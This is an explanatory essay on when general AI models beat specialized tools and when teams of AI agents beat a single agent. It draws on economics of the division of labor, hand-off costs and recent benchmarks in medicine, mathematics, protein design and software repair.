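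The same thing happened in medicine, but more slowly. Google's Med-PaLM, a general model tuned for medicine, answered 67.6% of a set of American medical licensing questions correctly at the end of 2022. Its successor reached 86.5% in 2023. Late that year, Microsoft researchers got 90.2% from GPT-4 with no medical fine-tuning. They gave it similar solved questions as examples, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from several attempts with the answer options in a different order. This took several calls per question, so the general model was more accurate but cost more to run. Multiple-choice exams are also a poor measure of how well either kind of model would treat patients.

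In mathematics, the switch from specialized to general models took a year. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google each scored 35 points, working from the ordinary English text within the students' time limit. Google had given its model extra training on mathematical problems and some hints about how to approach them, so it was still partly specialized.

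General models have made one narrow tool, Lean, more valuable. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A general model writes a proof in Lean, the checker reports the first step that does not follow, and the model repairs the proof and tries again. The checker applies a small set of logical rules and cannot find proofs itself. It has become more useful as general models have moved from contest problems to open research questions, because they now produce proofs too long for anyone to read with care. AlphaProof competed with general models at finding proofs, whereas Lean does a job they cannot do for themselves, since a model's own judgment that its proof is correct does not make the proof certain.

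### Proteins

The most informative recent contests are in protein design, because laboratories can test the results. A *binder* is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as a receptor on a cell, and can be the starting point for a drug. Designers usually generate a three-dimensional shape, find a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it, predict the structure of the result, and send the most promising candidates to a laboratory. Biologists have narrow models for every step.

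OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that general models can do the design work with reasoning and ordinary code. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets, and specialized models then supplied the sequences and screened the candidates. Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target. A Japanese summary of the results, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. OpenAI also had a model redesign the binding loops of six antibody fragments that already worked, which is a smaller change, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound.

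For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized model that generates protein shapes, reported a success rate of 19%, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out. The targets and the screening differed, so the two rates support only a rough ranking. Tests on a computer came out better for the general models:

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialized model |
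|---|---|---|
| Build a new protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% | RFdiffusion, 27.8% |
| Design a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | Proteina, 17.1% |
| Place a small molecule in a protein | 93% | DiffDock-L, 50% |

The 43.7% belongs to an unreleased internal model. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task, 凤凰网 reports. oaoage adds that OpenAI's models are weak at predicting a whole structure from a sequence, and that some scores may reflect memorized answers. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and biologists have newer specialized models. In October 2026, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced another, which it says surpasses its predecessors. So OpenAI's table partly compares its newest general model with an older specialized one.

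Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried a different division of labor. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gave Claude models the name and a few basic facts of each target, a budget for rented chips, and a 16,000-word prompt on how to run a design campaign. The models had to plan the campaign, install and run public protein-design software, and return 30 ranked designs per target. No one intervened in design decisions. Two outside laboratories made and tested the proteins. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound, with at least one success on 14 of the 15 targets. Of the designs Claude ranked first, 49% bound.

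Every binder in this experiment came from narrow models. Ten shape generators contributed, and SolubleMPNN wrote the sequences for 1,133 of the designs. The study also illustrates why a portfolio can beat any of its members. On earlier laboratory data, an average over three structure predictors scored 0.66 at separating real binders from failures, where 1 is perfect, while the best single predictor scored 0.62. For one target, a protein called RBX1, Claude's results can be loosely compared with human work. An open competition had produced 9 binders from 245 new designs, while Claude produced 28 from 90. The competition's entrants did not necessarily have the same tools or computing budget, which was $10,000 per target in Claude's single-target runs, so some of the difference may come from those.

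The two companies used different targets and tests, so comparing 27% with OpenAI's 11% does not establish that specialized models are better. Neither company ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to make designs for the same targets with a general model alone and with specialized tools. Both relied on specialized models to predict structures and select candidates. The practical choice for a company that wants a binder today is to have a general agent run the specialized tools, which are free to download. OpenAI's results change how long the shape generators can be expected to outperform the agent that calls them.

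### Chess, and small models for one task

Chess is the clearest case of a narrow tool outperforming general models. Stockfish, a free chess program, runs on an ordinary laptop and plays far better than any human. Rosenblat recalls that the first ChatGPT models often made illegal moves. Later models play better, but a large general model uses more computation just to play legal moves than Stockfish uses to beat a grandmaster. The rules of chess also never change, so nobody has to retrain Stockfish to keep up with changes in the world. A general agent can also run Stockfish to find a good move.

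Rosenblat gives several examples of small models that beat large ones at ordinary office work. One model with 4 billion parameters did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some web research tests, and another of that size did better than the GPT-5 models in a few kinds of negotiation, such as over salary. A third small model runs commands on a computer for a larger model, with no loss in quality. The Docling models, which turn PDF pages into text, start at 258 million parameters.

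An advocate selected these examples, and the first two comparisons use general models from 2025, which their developers have since replaced with much stronger ones. Those comparisons also cover only a few tests each. A model that wins a scripted salary negotiation may not do as well with a real employee who has another offer. The examples of running commands and reading PDFs are more convincing, because the small model only has to be good enough at those tasks and cheaper.

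Rosenblat also reports that Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla said general models make most sense while a company is still working out what its problem is. The machine maker might start with a general agent, see which steps the agent gets wrong in which languages, and only then know what a narrow tool should do. It can then train the tool on the agent's corrected work.

### What decides a contest

General models took over in finance, medical exams and contest mathematics because those tasks rest on language and reasoning, which improve whenever the core model does. Hasan and colleagues describe the usual trade-off as one between generality and accuracy for a given level of complexity. GPT-4 could be both more general and more accurate than BloombergGPT because it was much more complex. Users pay for that complexity only through the price per call. The owner of a specialized model has to pay for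 improvements that reach only one field, while improvements to a general model reach every field at once.

A better general model helps less where the answer depends on data that outsiders don't have, such as Travelers' underwriting records. But a company with private data doesn't necessarily need a private model, because a general one can read the relevant part with each request. Suppose an insurer's claims rules take up 50,000 tokens, and a general model charges $1 per million tokens it reads. Rereading the rules for a million claims a year would cost $50,000. If the provider charges a tenth of the price for text it has kept from an earlier request, as many do, the cost falls to $5,000, which would hardly pay for a fine-tuning project. If the useful knowledge lies in past claims, however, there may be too much to read with each request. A million claims at 1,000 tokens each come to a billion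 tokens, more than a model can read at once, so the insurer has to search them for similar cases or train on them.

Speed and price favor narrow tools mostly where the volume is very large and the task never varies. A bank has a fraction of a second to decide whether a card payment looks fraudulent, and it makes that decision millions of times a day. Hasan and colleagues describe the older statistical models used for fraud detection and credit scoring as highly accurate within their narrow scope. These models need no grammar, so the shared core would add time and expense without helping. The manual is the opposite case because it takes few calls, isn't urgent and involves a lot of language.

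Progress in general models can help a specialized model as well as hurt it. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reports that GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in all five categories of OpenAI's own tests, including chemistry and experiment design. OpenAI has since added GPT-5.5's abilities to it, and can presumably do the same with each later model. A company that keeps its training data and tests can update its specialized model in the same way, using openly available models. The specialized model then stays ahead of its base model, but the company pays the fixed cost again with every new generation. If retuning and retesting cost $20,000 and a better base model appears twice a year, the tool has to save more than $40,000 a year to be worth keeping.

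## The cost of handing work from one tool to another

Tests of narrow tools usually start with clean input and end when the tool gives an answer. In a portfolio, another tool has to supply that input and a third has to use the answer. For example, translations have to reach the layout tool with the warnings still marked as warnings, and if a German sentence is too long for its space, the layout tool has to get a shorter one from the translator. The savings calculated in the last two sections don't include the cost of these handoffs.

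### The best size for a team

Becker and Murphy, whose article first appeared in 1992, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits the division of labor before the size of the market, Smith's limit, does. In their model, a product needs a wide range of tasks, and the team has to complete all of them. A team of n identical workers splits the range equally, so each worker does 1/n of it. Narrower work makes a worker more productive, because skill learned for one task then pays off over more hours. But larger teams are harder to coordinate. Members have more reason to shirk when their share of the result is small, they can hold out for better terms, and they misinform each other more often. Output per worker is the difference:

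**y = B(n) − C(n)**

B is what each worker produces in a team of n specialists, and C is the coordination cost per worker. For AI tools, a "worker" can represent a fixed amount of computation. A company that owns all its tools avoids most of the bargaining but still has to deal with misunderstandings.

Suppose B is 10 times the square root of n, and C is simply n.

| Team size | Gain, 10√n | Coordination cost, n | Net output per worker |
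|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The best team has 25 members, so the size of the market would matter only if fewer than 25 workers were available, and the town has 1,000. In general, if the gain from a team of n members is an^θ and the cost is λn^β, with β larger than θ, the best size is (θa/(βλ))^(1/(β−θ)).

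If the coordination cost per worker falls by half, to n/2, the best team grows to 100 and output per worker rises to 50. Each worker's coordination cost also rises to 50, twice what it was before, because the team is four times as large. A company that finds a cheaper way to connect its tools may therefore end up with more tools and spend more on connecting them.

Becker and Murphy point out that several factories made pins in Smith's England. If market size had been the only limit on specialization, the factories could have merged and divided the work further. Presumably they stayed separate because coordinating one big factory would have cost more than the finer division gained. Becker and Murphy admit that the factories may have made different qualities of pin or served different towns, although pins were cheap to ship. They also note that most pediatricians treat all the common childhood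 diseases, though each would learn more by treating only one. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, so if pediatricians specialized by disease, parents would have to see several to find out. A company with a hundred narrow tools has the same problem, because it has to identify the kind of request before it can choose a tool.

In Becker and Murphy's model, growing general knowledge makes specialists more productive, as medical training makes it easier to learn surgery. Raising the 10 in the example to 12 increases the best team size to 36 and output to 36 per member. They estimate that no more than 15% of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% in the United States when they wrote. General knowledge may have the opposite effect in AI, because an AI model with knowledge of every field gains less from specializing in one. If the gain is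 10 times the fourth root of n instead of the square root, the best team has three members who produce 10.2 each, only slightly more than the 9 a worker produces alone. But a better general model is also a better starting point for fine-tuning, so progress in AI could raise or lower the best team size.

### How errors multiply

Becker and Murphy subtract coordination as a single cost. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) studies jobs in which a mistake at any step can ruin the whole product. Each step has a quality q, the average share of the product's value that survives the step. If mistakes are independent, multiplying the qualities of all the steps gives the average share that survives the whole job. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, all twenty succeed 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that drops to 36%.

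The 36% figure assumes that the steps fail independently. If all twenty steps, each 95% reliable, fail on the same manuals, perhaps because the scans are unreadable, then 95% of manuals get through. If no two steps fail on the same manual, none get through.

Kremer also assumed that a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. AI can sometimes get around this by trying twice. If a step works 90% of the time, two independent attempts will include at least one success 99% of the time. But a person or tool has to identify the successful attempt, and copies of the same model may make the same mistake.

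Because the success rates of the steps multiply, improving one tool helps more when the other tools are good. Suppose a company improves one of twenty steps from 95% to 99%. The success rate of the whole job rises by 3.3 percentage points if the other nineteen steps each work 99% of the time, but by only 1.5 points if they each work 95% of the time.

Dividing a job doesn't create errors by itself. Kremer saw no reason to expect more mistakes when one worker puts on the bolt and another puts on the nut. A waiter's job can count as one task with a quality of 0.97, or as three tasks (taking the order, serving and collecting the bill) of about 0.99 each, and the result is about the same. A portfolio adds errors at the hand-offs between tools. Suppose a general agent gets each of three steps right 95% of the time, so it completes 86% of jobs. Three narrow tools at 97% would complete 91%. If each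 of the two hand-offs between them also works 97% of the time, the portfolio completes 86%, the same as the general agent.

Checking work between steps reduces the damage from mistakes. In Rembrandt's workshop, one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable. Kremer showed that in this kind of work the best workers should come last, because a late mistake wastes more finished work. Suppose two steps cost €10 each, one tool succeeds 80% of the time and the other 95%, and work restarts as soon as a step fails. Each finished item costs about €23.70 on average if the weaker tool goes first and €25.70 if it goes second.

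This argument is weaker for computer files, because a failed layout doesn't destroy the translation. If the company keeps the translation and repeats only the layout, the item costs about €23 in either order.

### What gets lost between AI systems

Some hand-offs fail because one detail is left out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build AI agents, describes a coordinator that passed the programming work to a second agent but omitted the name of the field that held the uploaded file. The second agent's code looked for the file under three other names, so the finished software never received the contract it was supposed to review. A single agent that reads the specification and writes the code itself doesn't have to pass the field name to another agent.

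A hand-off can also fail because the sender hasn't yet worked out what the receiver needs. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. In one set-up, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which got about as far in eight rounds as the single agent did in four.

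Liu then changed what the agents passed on. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm by itself. In a third version, the next agent still received only a 300-character note, but the agent writing it could read the record of every earlier round. This removed 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. Most of the damage therefore came from summarizing summaries, since a rule that takes several rounds to notice never reaches the note if each writer has seen only one round. Telling writers to record their evidence or keep a structured list of what they knew helped little. A company whose tools pass work along should keep the full record and write each summary from it.

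Passing on the complete record works less well when a different model receives it. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through repairing real software bugs. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over from the cheaper Haiku 4.5 with Haiku's full record, it solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.61. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus solved 79% at an average cost of $0.90, including the cost of the discarded work. With two GPT-5.6 models, continuing cost less than restarting ($0.36 against $0.51) but solved fewer tasks (68% against 84%).

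When the stronger model, Opus, went first, its record helped Haiku. Haiku solved 66% of the tasks when it received Opus's record along with its edits to the code, and 61% when it received only the edits. So what to hand over depends on which system is receiving it.

### One check for several steps

A person who checks the work at every boundary can catch many of these errors, but the checks take time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, built a model around that cost. A worker has a sequence of steps to complete. For each step, the worker can do it by hand, or let an AI do it and check the result, repeating until the result is right. If the AI does several steps in a row, the worker checks only the output of the last one. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain. If the final check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities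 q₁ to qₖ, the expected time is

**t ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ).**

Suppose an AI succeeds at three steps 90%, 70% and 90% of the time, and each check takes 6 minutes. A person would need 15, 7 and 15 minutes to do the same steps.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person does everything | 15 + 7 + 15 | 37.0 |
| AI does everything, with a check after each step | 6/0.9 + 6/0.7 + 6/0.9 | 21.9 |
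| Person does the middle step, AI the others | 6/0.9 + 7 + 6/0.9 | 20.3 |
| AI does everything, with one check at the end | 6/(0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9) | 10.6 |

On its own, the middle step takes 7 minutes by hand and 8.6 with the AI. Giving it to the AI still cuts the total time almost in half, because the person no longer has to stop the work after the first step, check it, do the second step and restart the AI.

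Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a person is better at two of three steps and the AI succeeds at one of them only 30% of the time. The chain takes 15.6 units of time, while giving each step to whoever does it better takes 35.4. The chain fails about three times in four, so the worker checks almost four attempts on average.

The result assumes that AI attempts cost nothing, that the check catches every error, and that a repeated attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But an AI that fails because a step is beyond it will probably fail again. The result also assumes that checking a chain takes no longer than checking its last step. That is doubtful for the manual, because a neat Finnish page can contain a wrong torque figure, and finding it means checking the translation as well as the layout. In the three-step example, the single check can take up to 11.5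 minutes instead of 6 before giving the middle step to the person becomes the better arrangement.

The order of the steps also affects how long the work takes. Demirer and colleagues consider a task with two steps that are fairly easy for AI (8 minutes each by hand, 6 to check, 70% success) and two that are hard for it (6 minutes each by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). If easy and hard steps alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. For the same reason, improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then suddenly make a longer chain worthwhile, which removes a handoff between person and machine.

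### Adding a better tool to a chain

Demirer and colleagues write about people and AI, so applying their model to narrow tools extends it. One difference is that two tools can pass files to each other without a person checking in between, so a portfolio can also run as a chain with one check at the end. But putting a narrow tool in the middle of a general agent's chain adds two hand-offs, one into the tool and one out.

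Suppose a narrow tool does the middle step with 95% success instead of the general agent's 70%. If hand-offs took no time, the expected time would fall from 10.6 minutes to 6/(0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9) = 7.8. But if an employee spends a minute and a half on each of the two hand-offs, exporting files and explaining what to do, every attempt takes 9 minutes of human time instead of 6, and the expected time rises to 11.7 minutes, longer than with the general agent alone. The narrow tool saves time only if each hand-off takes less than about 64 seconds.

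Software can take over the hand-offs, which replaces the employee's time with a chance of error. If each hand-off works with probability h, and checking takes the same time either way, the narrow tool wins only when

**its success rate × h² > the general agent's success rate.**

If hand-offs work 95% of the time, h² is about 0.90. Even a perfect tool would then be less reliable than a general agent that gets the step right 91% of the time. As general agents improve at a step, hand-offs to a specialist must also become more reliable, or the specialist stops being worth calling.

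A tool at the beginning or end of a chain needs only one hand-off, while a tool in the middle needs two. This favors narrow tools that turn a PDF into text before the agent starts or typeset the pages after it finishes.

### Tests of the chain model

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two datasets. The first is O*NET, an American government database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. They combined it with human judgments of which tasks AI could speed up, and with Anthropic's index of the tasks that appear in millions of conversations with Claude. O*NET doesn't give the order of the tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini arrange them. The second dataset, from the American Productivity & Quality Center, contains 13,482 steps in 525 groups of business processes, in the order that practitioners wrote down. It has no information about AI, so they gave each step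 the labels of the most similar O*NET task. Only 4% of the business steps were labeled as done with AI, compared with 13% of O*NET tasks.

The first prediction was that steps done with AI come in runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than those Demirer and colleagues got by shuffling the steps at random 1,000 times. The runs were still short, and even in O*NET more than half must have been a single step.

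They also predicted that AI is more likely to do a given kind of step when it also does the neighboring steps. Among 10,708 O*NET tasks, people were 11 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they used it for the task just before, and the same held for the task just after. Comparing only tasks within the same family of occupations, or the same kind of activity, reduced the difference to 4 to 6 points. With these controls, using AI for the task two places away made no clear difference. The business processes had too few comparable steps for this test.

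Finally, Demirer and colleagues predicted that people use less AI where the steps suited to it are scattered. Among business processes with the same share of suitable steps, the share of steps done with AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in scattering. In O*NET the estimated drop was 0.01 to 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. They think the effect appears only in data that include the real order of the steps. That is plausible, but the business data also have rougher AI labels.

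They call all three results associations, not causal effects. People might use AI for neighboring tasks simply because both involve writing. The usage index dates from 2025, before current agents, and covers one company's chatbot. The tests also compare AI with manual work, so they can't show whether a general agent does better than a set of narrow tools.

### Where to cut a job

A hand-off is easier at some points in a job than at others. Demirer and colleagues distinguish "natural seams", such as a finished design or an approved specification, from breaks partway through a task, where the next worker has to reconstruct what the last one knew. They add this distinction to a version of Babbage's argument in which a worker's hourly pay is the sum of the skills the job needs.

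Suppose three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours, and each worker costs the total skill their tasks need multiplied by the hours they work. One worker doing everything costs 6 × 5 = 30, while three specialists cost 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. Now suppose the worker handing off spends 3 hours on the hand-off after the first task and half an hour on the one after the second. Three specialists then cost 18.5, while giving the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another costs 18. This is the cheapest arrangement because it avoids the long hand-off and keeps the short one. Professors wipe their own blackboards for the same reason, since finding and instructing somebody cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

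*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) offers a way to find where work is easy to hand from one tool to another. It describes a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly, whose walls between rooms insulate well, and whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room settles at a single temperature within a few hours, and one thermometer per room is then enough to describe the building. The rooms may still differ from each other, but after several days the whole building is the same temperature. Simon calls such a system *nearly decomposable* because interactions inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak but not zero. In the short run each part behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends on the others only through something like an average.

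For a job, this means dividing the work where little information has to cross, so that a short message can replace a long explanation. Simon noted that company departments resemble the rooms, since employees usually deal more with their own department than with others. Becker and Murphy make a similar point about historians, who specialize in fairly self-contained periods because an expert on only a few years would constantly have to rely on experts on the years before and after.

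The company can divide the work on the manual by step or by language. Suppose that in each of the ten languages the checker sends the translator 40 questions and the layout tool sends back 10 sentences to shorten, and that 30 sentences in the English original are ambiguous in every language. With one tool per step, 500 exchanges pass between tools. With one agent per language, which translates, checks and lays out its own version, only the 30 questions about the ambiguous sentences pass between agents. At 50 cents each, the exchanges cost €250 in the first arrangement and €15 in the second, so the tools specialized by step are worth using only if they save more than €235 per manual in other ways.

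Simon's best-known illustration is about two watchmakers who build watches with 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart whenever he has to answer the phone, while Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups at a time. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch if there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time one of them adds a part. An exact count gives a ratio of about 2,000, with about 2.3 million attempts to add a part for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora. AI agents also get interrupted, for example when a program crashes or a job becomes too long for the model to read at once. A boundary between finished parts can therefore be worthwhile even when the same model works on both sides, because a failure then loses only the part in progress.

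Few jobs divide into fully independent parts. Simon pointed out that consumers are strongly linked to most industries, so an economy doesn't separate neatly into sectors. Similarly, all ten versions of the manual depend on the list of approved part names, so if the company renames a valve, every version has to change, however the work is divided. Information like that belongs in one file that every tool reads directly, so that nobody has to remember to mention it in a hand-off.

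## Teams of AI agents measured against a single agent

In Becker and Murphy's model, a team has a best size, beyond which coordination costs grow faster than the gain from dividing the work. Researchers have recently measured both the gain and the coordination costs for *agent teams*, in which several AI agents divide a job and exchange messages.

Most of these teams consist of copies of one model that differ only in their instructions, if at all. The experiments therefore measure what a company gains when copies work at the same time, each on less material, and check each other's results. They can't show what a fine-tuned translator or a protein-design model would add, because the copies have no separate expertise to combine.

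### One agent against four kinds of team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to four kinds of team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In an *independent* team, several agents attempt the task without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. A *centralized* team has a coordinator that also checks the results. A *decentralized* team has no coordinator, and its agents debate in rounds until they agree. A *hybrid* team has a coordinator, but its workers can also message each other.

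The tasks came from six benchmarks. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and reasoning budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, so the members of a team had to split the budget that the single agent had to itself. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change for the best and worst kind of team. For example, a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +81%.

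| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
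| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

On average, the teams performed 0.3% worse than the single agent. The figures for command-line tasks and software bugs are the least certain, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems.

Financial analysis suits a team because its subtasks don't depend on each other. The coordinator could assign one agent to the news, another to the company's regulatory filings and a third to its operations, then combine their findings. The single agent went through the sources one at a time and covered fewer.

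In the planning tasks, an agent must craft objects in the game Minecraft. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into the right pattern and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, although all of them could already see the inventory.

The messages also used up the token budget. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, which left about 670 of the 4,800 tokens for each turn. Centralized teams took 27.7 turns, with about 170 tokens each, and hybrid teams took 44.3, with about 110. The experiment shows that splitting a sequential job wastes effort, but the loss might have been smaller with a larger budget.

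Kim and colleagues also tried mixing stronger and weaker models from the same three companies on the web research tasks. Centralized teams with mixed models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than those using only the stronger model. Decentralized teams gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members. The experiment varied the models' strength rather than their field of specialization, and Kim and colleagues leave teams with field-specific fine-tuning to future work.

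### When one agent leaves little to gain

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops being worthwhile once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Part of the reason is that a stronger single agent leaves less room for improvement. A team could in principle nearly triple a score of 35%, but it can raise a score of 90% by at most a ninth, and it still has the overhead of messages between agents.

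The results follow this rule only loosely. Decentralized teams gained a little on the office tasks, although the single agent already solved 63% of them. On the command-line tasks, the single agent solved only 34%, yet no kind of team gained more than 2%. Kim and colleagues also rated each benchmark's complexity by how hard it is and how much its steps depend on each other. Financial analysis and Minecraft planning got almost the same rating, but teams gained 81% on financial analysis and lost up to 70% on Minecraft planning. Whether the parts of a job can be done separately seems to matter more than how complex the job is.

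The statistical evidence for the 45% rule is also weaker than it first looks. The rule rests on an interaction between the single agent's score and the number of agents in Kim and colleagues' regression. The interaction is strong if all 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark count as separate evidence. But they come from only six benchmarks, and after accounting for that, Kim and colleagues treat the interaction as an unconfirmed pattern. The single agent's score remains significant by itself, and they cite this in support of the rule, but that effect alone mostly shows that teams do well on the tasks where a single agent does well.

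The study also tested teams of one to nine agents, using two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralized teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralized teams gained little beyond five. This rise and fall is the hump-shaped curve that Becker and Murphy predicted.

Single agents have improved a lot since these tests. The average single agent fixed 52% of the software bugs. In the more recent experiment by Ganz and colleagues, a GPT-5.6 model that started afresh solved 84% of its repair tasks. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but a team of copies can now improve much less on a single agent in jobs of that length. Any large gains from teams should come from jobs that one agent still usually fails.

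### Equal budgets and the price of speed

A team can beat a single agent simply because it does more work. Suppose an agent solves a kind of problem 40% of the time, and a test can recognize a correct answer. If failures are independent, four agents that each try once will solve 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87% of the problems. One agent that tries four times and runs the same test will also solve 87%, so the improvement comes from the extra attempts rather than from teamwork.

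Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, quoted in VentureBeat's *Are you paying an AI 'swarm tax'?*, argue that many published comparisons are flawed because teams get extra calls to the model and longer reasoning. They compared teams and single agents under a fixed budget of "thinking tokens", which counts only the text a model writes while reasoning. VentureBeat reports that under fixed budgets, elaborate teams often do worse than a strong single agent.

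In the example, the team's advantage is that it finishes in a quarter of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an analysis quoted in *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), estimated that a team of four agents cooperating on one job needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each member therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because the members work at the same time, the team could in theory finish in half the time.

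More generally, Ord finds that having ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If n agents are worth n^λ times the tokens of one, then λ lies between about 0.5 and 0.7. To match a single agent, the team needs

**n^(1−λ) times the tokens and n^(−λ) times the time.**

| Agents | Tokens, λ = 0.5 | Time, λ = 0.5 | Tokens, λ = 0.7 | Time, λ = 0.7 |
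|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 0.04 |

Ord's result for four agents matches λ = 0.5. Economists who study research call these diminishing returns the "stepping on toes" effect, because people working on the same problem partly duplicate each other's work. Imas and colleagues cite Ord and a study by Bertalanič and Fortuna for the conclusion that adding agents brings roughly half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer.

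Suppose one agent does a job in eight hours for €40. At λ = 0.5, four agents would cost €80 and take four hours, so the team is worth using if the company would pay more than €40 to have the result four hours sooner. The machine maker probably wouldn't pay that for a routine manual, but it might for a safety notice about a machine already in use.

### Dividing the reading

Budgets that count only reasoning leave out the repeated processing of input, which teams can reduce. An agent normally sends its whole record of the job back to the model at every turn, so the model reprocesses everything the agent has already read. If the agent reads a text in k equal portions, one per turn, the model processes (k + 1)/2 times the length of the text in total.

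Documentation from Doubleword, which offers a service for running agent teams, describes an audit of the company's own software, 512 files containing about 2.4 million tokens. The company projected that one agent with a long memory would process about 300 million tokens, or 125 times the size of the code. The formula gives that figure for 249 turns, or roughly two files per turn. A team of agents did the same audit with 5.6 million tokens, including those used by a coordinator, a verifier that challenged each finding and an agent that wrote the report.

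The saving comes from giving each worker a short record. If 25 workers each read a twenty-fifth of the code in ten turns, each processes its share 5.5 times over, for a total of 5.5 × 2.4 million = 13.2 million tokens instead of 300 million. Doubleword, which has a service to sell, estimated the single agent's cost without running one. Providers charge less for repeated text, but Doubleword still puts the single agent's bill at about $300 after that discount.

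Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, reaches a similar view from its own agent teams. It separates planners, which never write code, from workers, which never plan. It suspects that its large teams succeed more because of short, uncluttered records than because of parallel work, and it finds that the separation also helps small teams.

A single agent could get much of this saving by auditing two files, writing down what it found, clearing its record and going on to the next two. It would take longer than a team and, like a team whose workers each read a few files, could miss a fault that shows only in a comparison of distant files. For the same reason, Liu's chains of note-writing agents missed rules that took several rounds to notice.

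This makes it possible to replace many teams with one agent that loads each role's instructions in turn, as the machine maker's agent could do with its skills, which avoids hand-off errors. In the Google experiments, the single agent had the same tools as the teams and averaged 46.6% over all the tests. Decentralized teams, the best kind, averaged 47.7% but took 3.6 times as many turns.

Separate copies are still useful where the roles need separate records. A checker that has read the translator's reasons for choosing a word may accept the choice too easily, and in a long job the typesetting instructions can end up buried under hundreds of pages of Finnish. The company can test this with little effort by running the checking step once in the same record and once in a new one, and counting the errors found each time.

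### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined failed runs of agent teams and identified 14 ways they fail, in three groups: poor specification of the task or the roles, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of the result. According to Imas and colleagues, the teams failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

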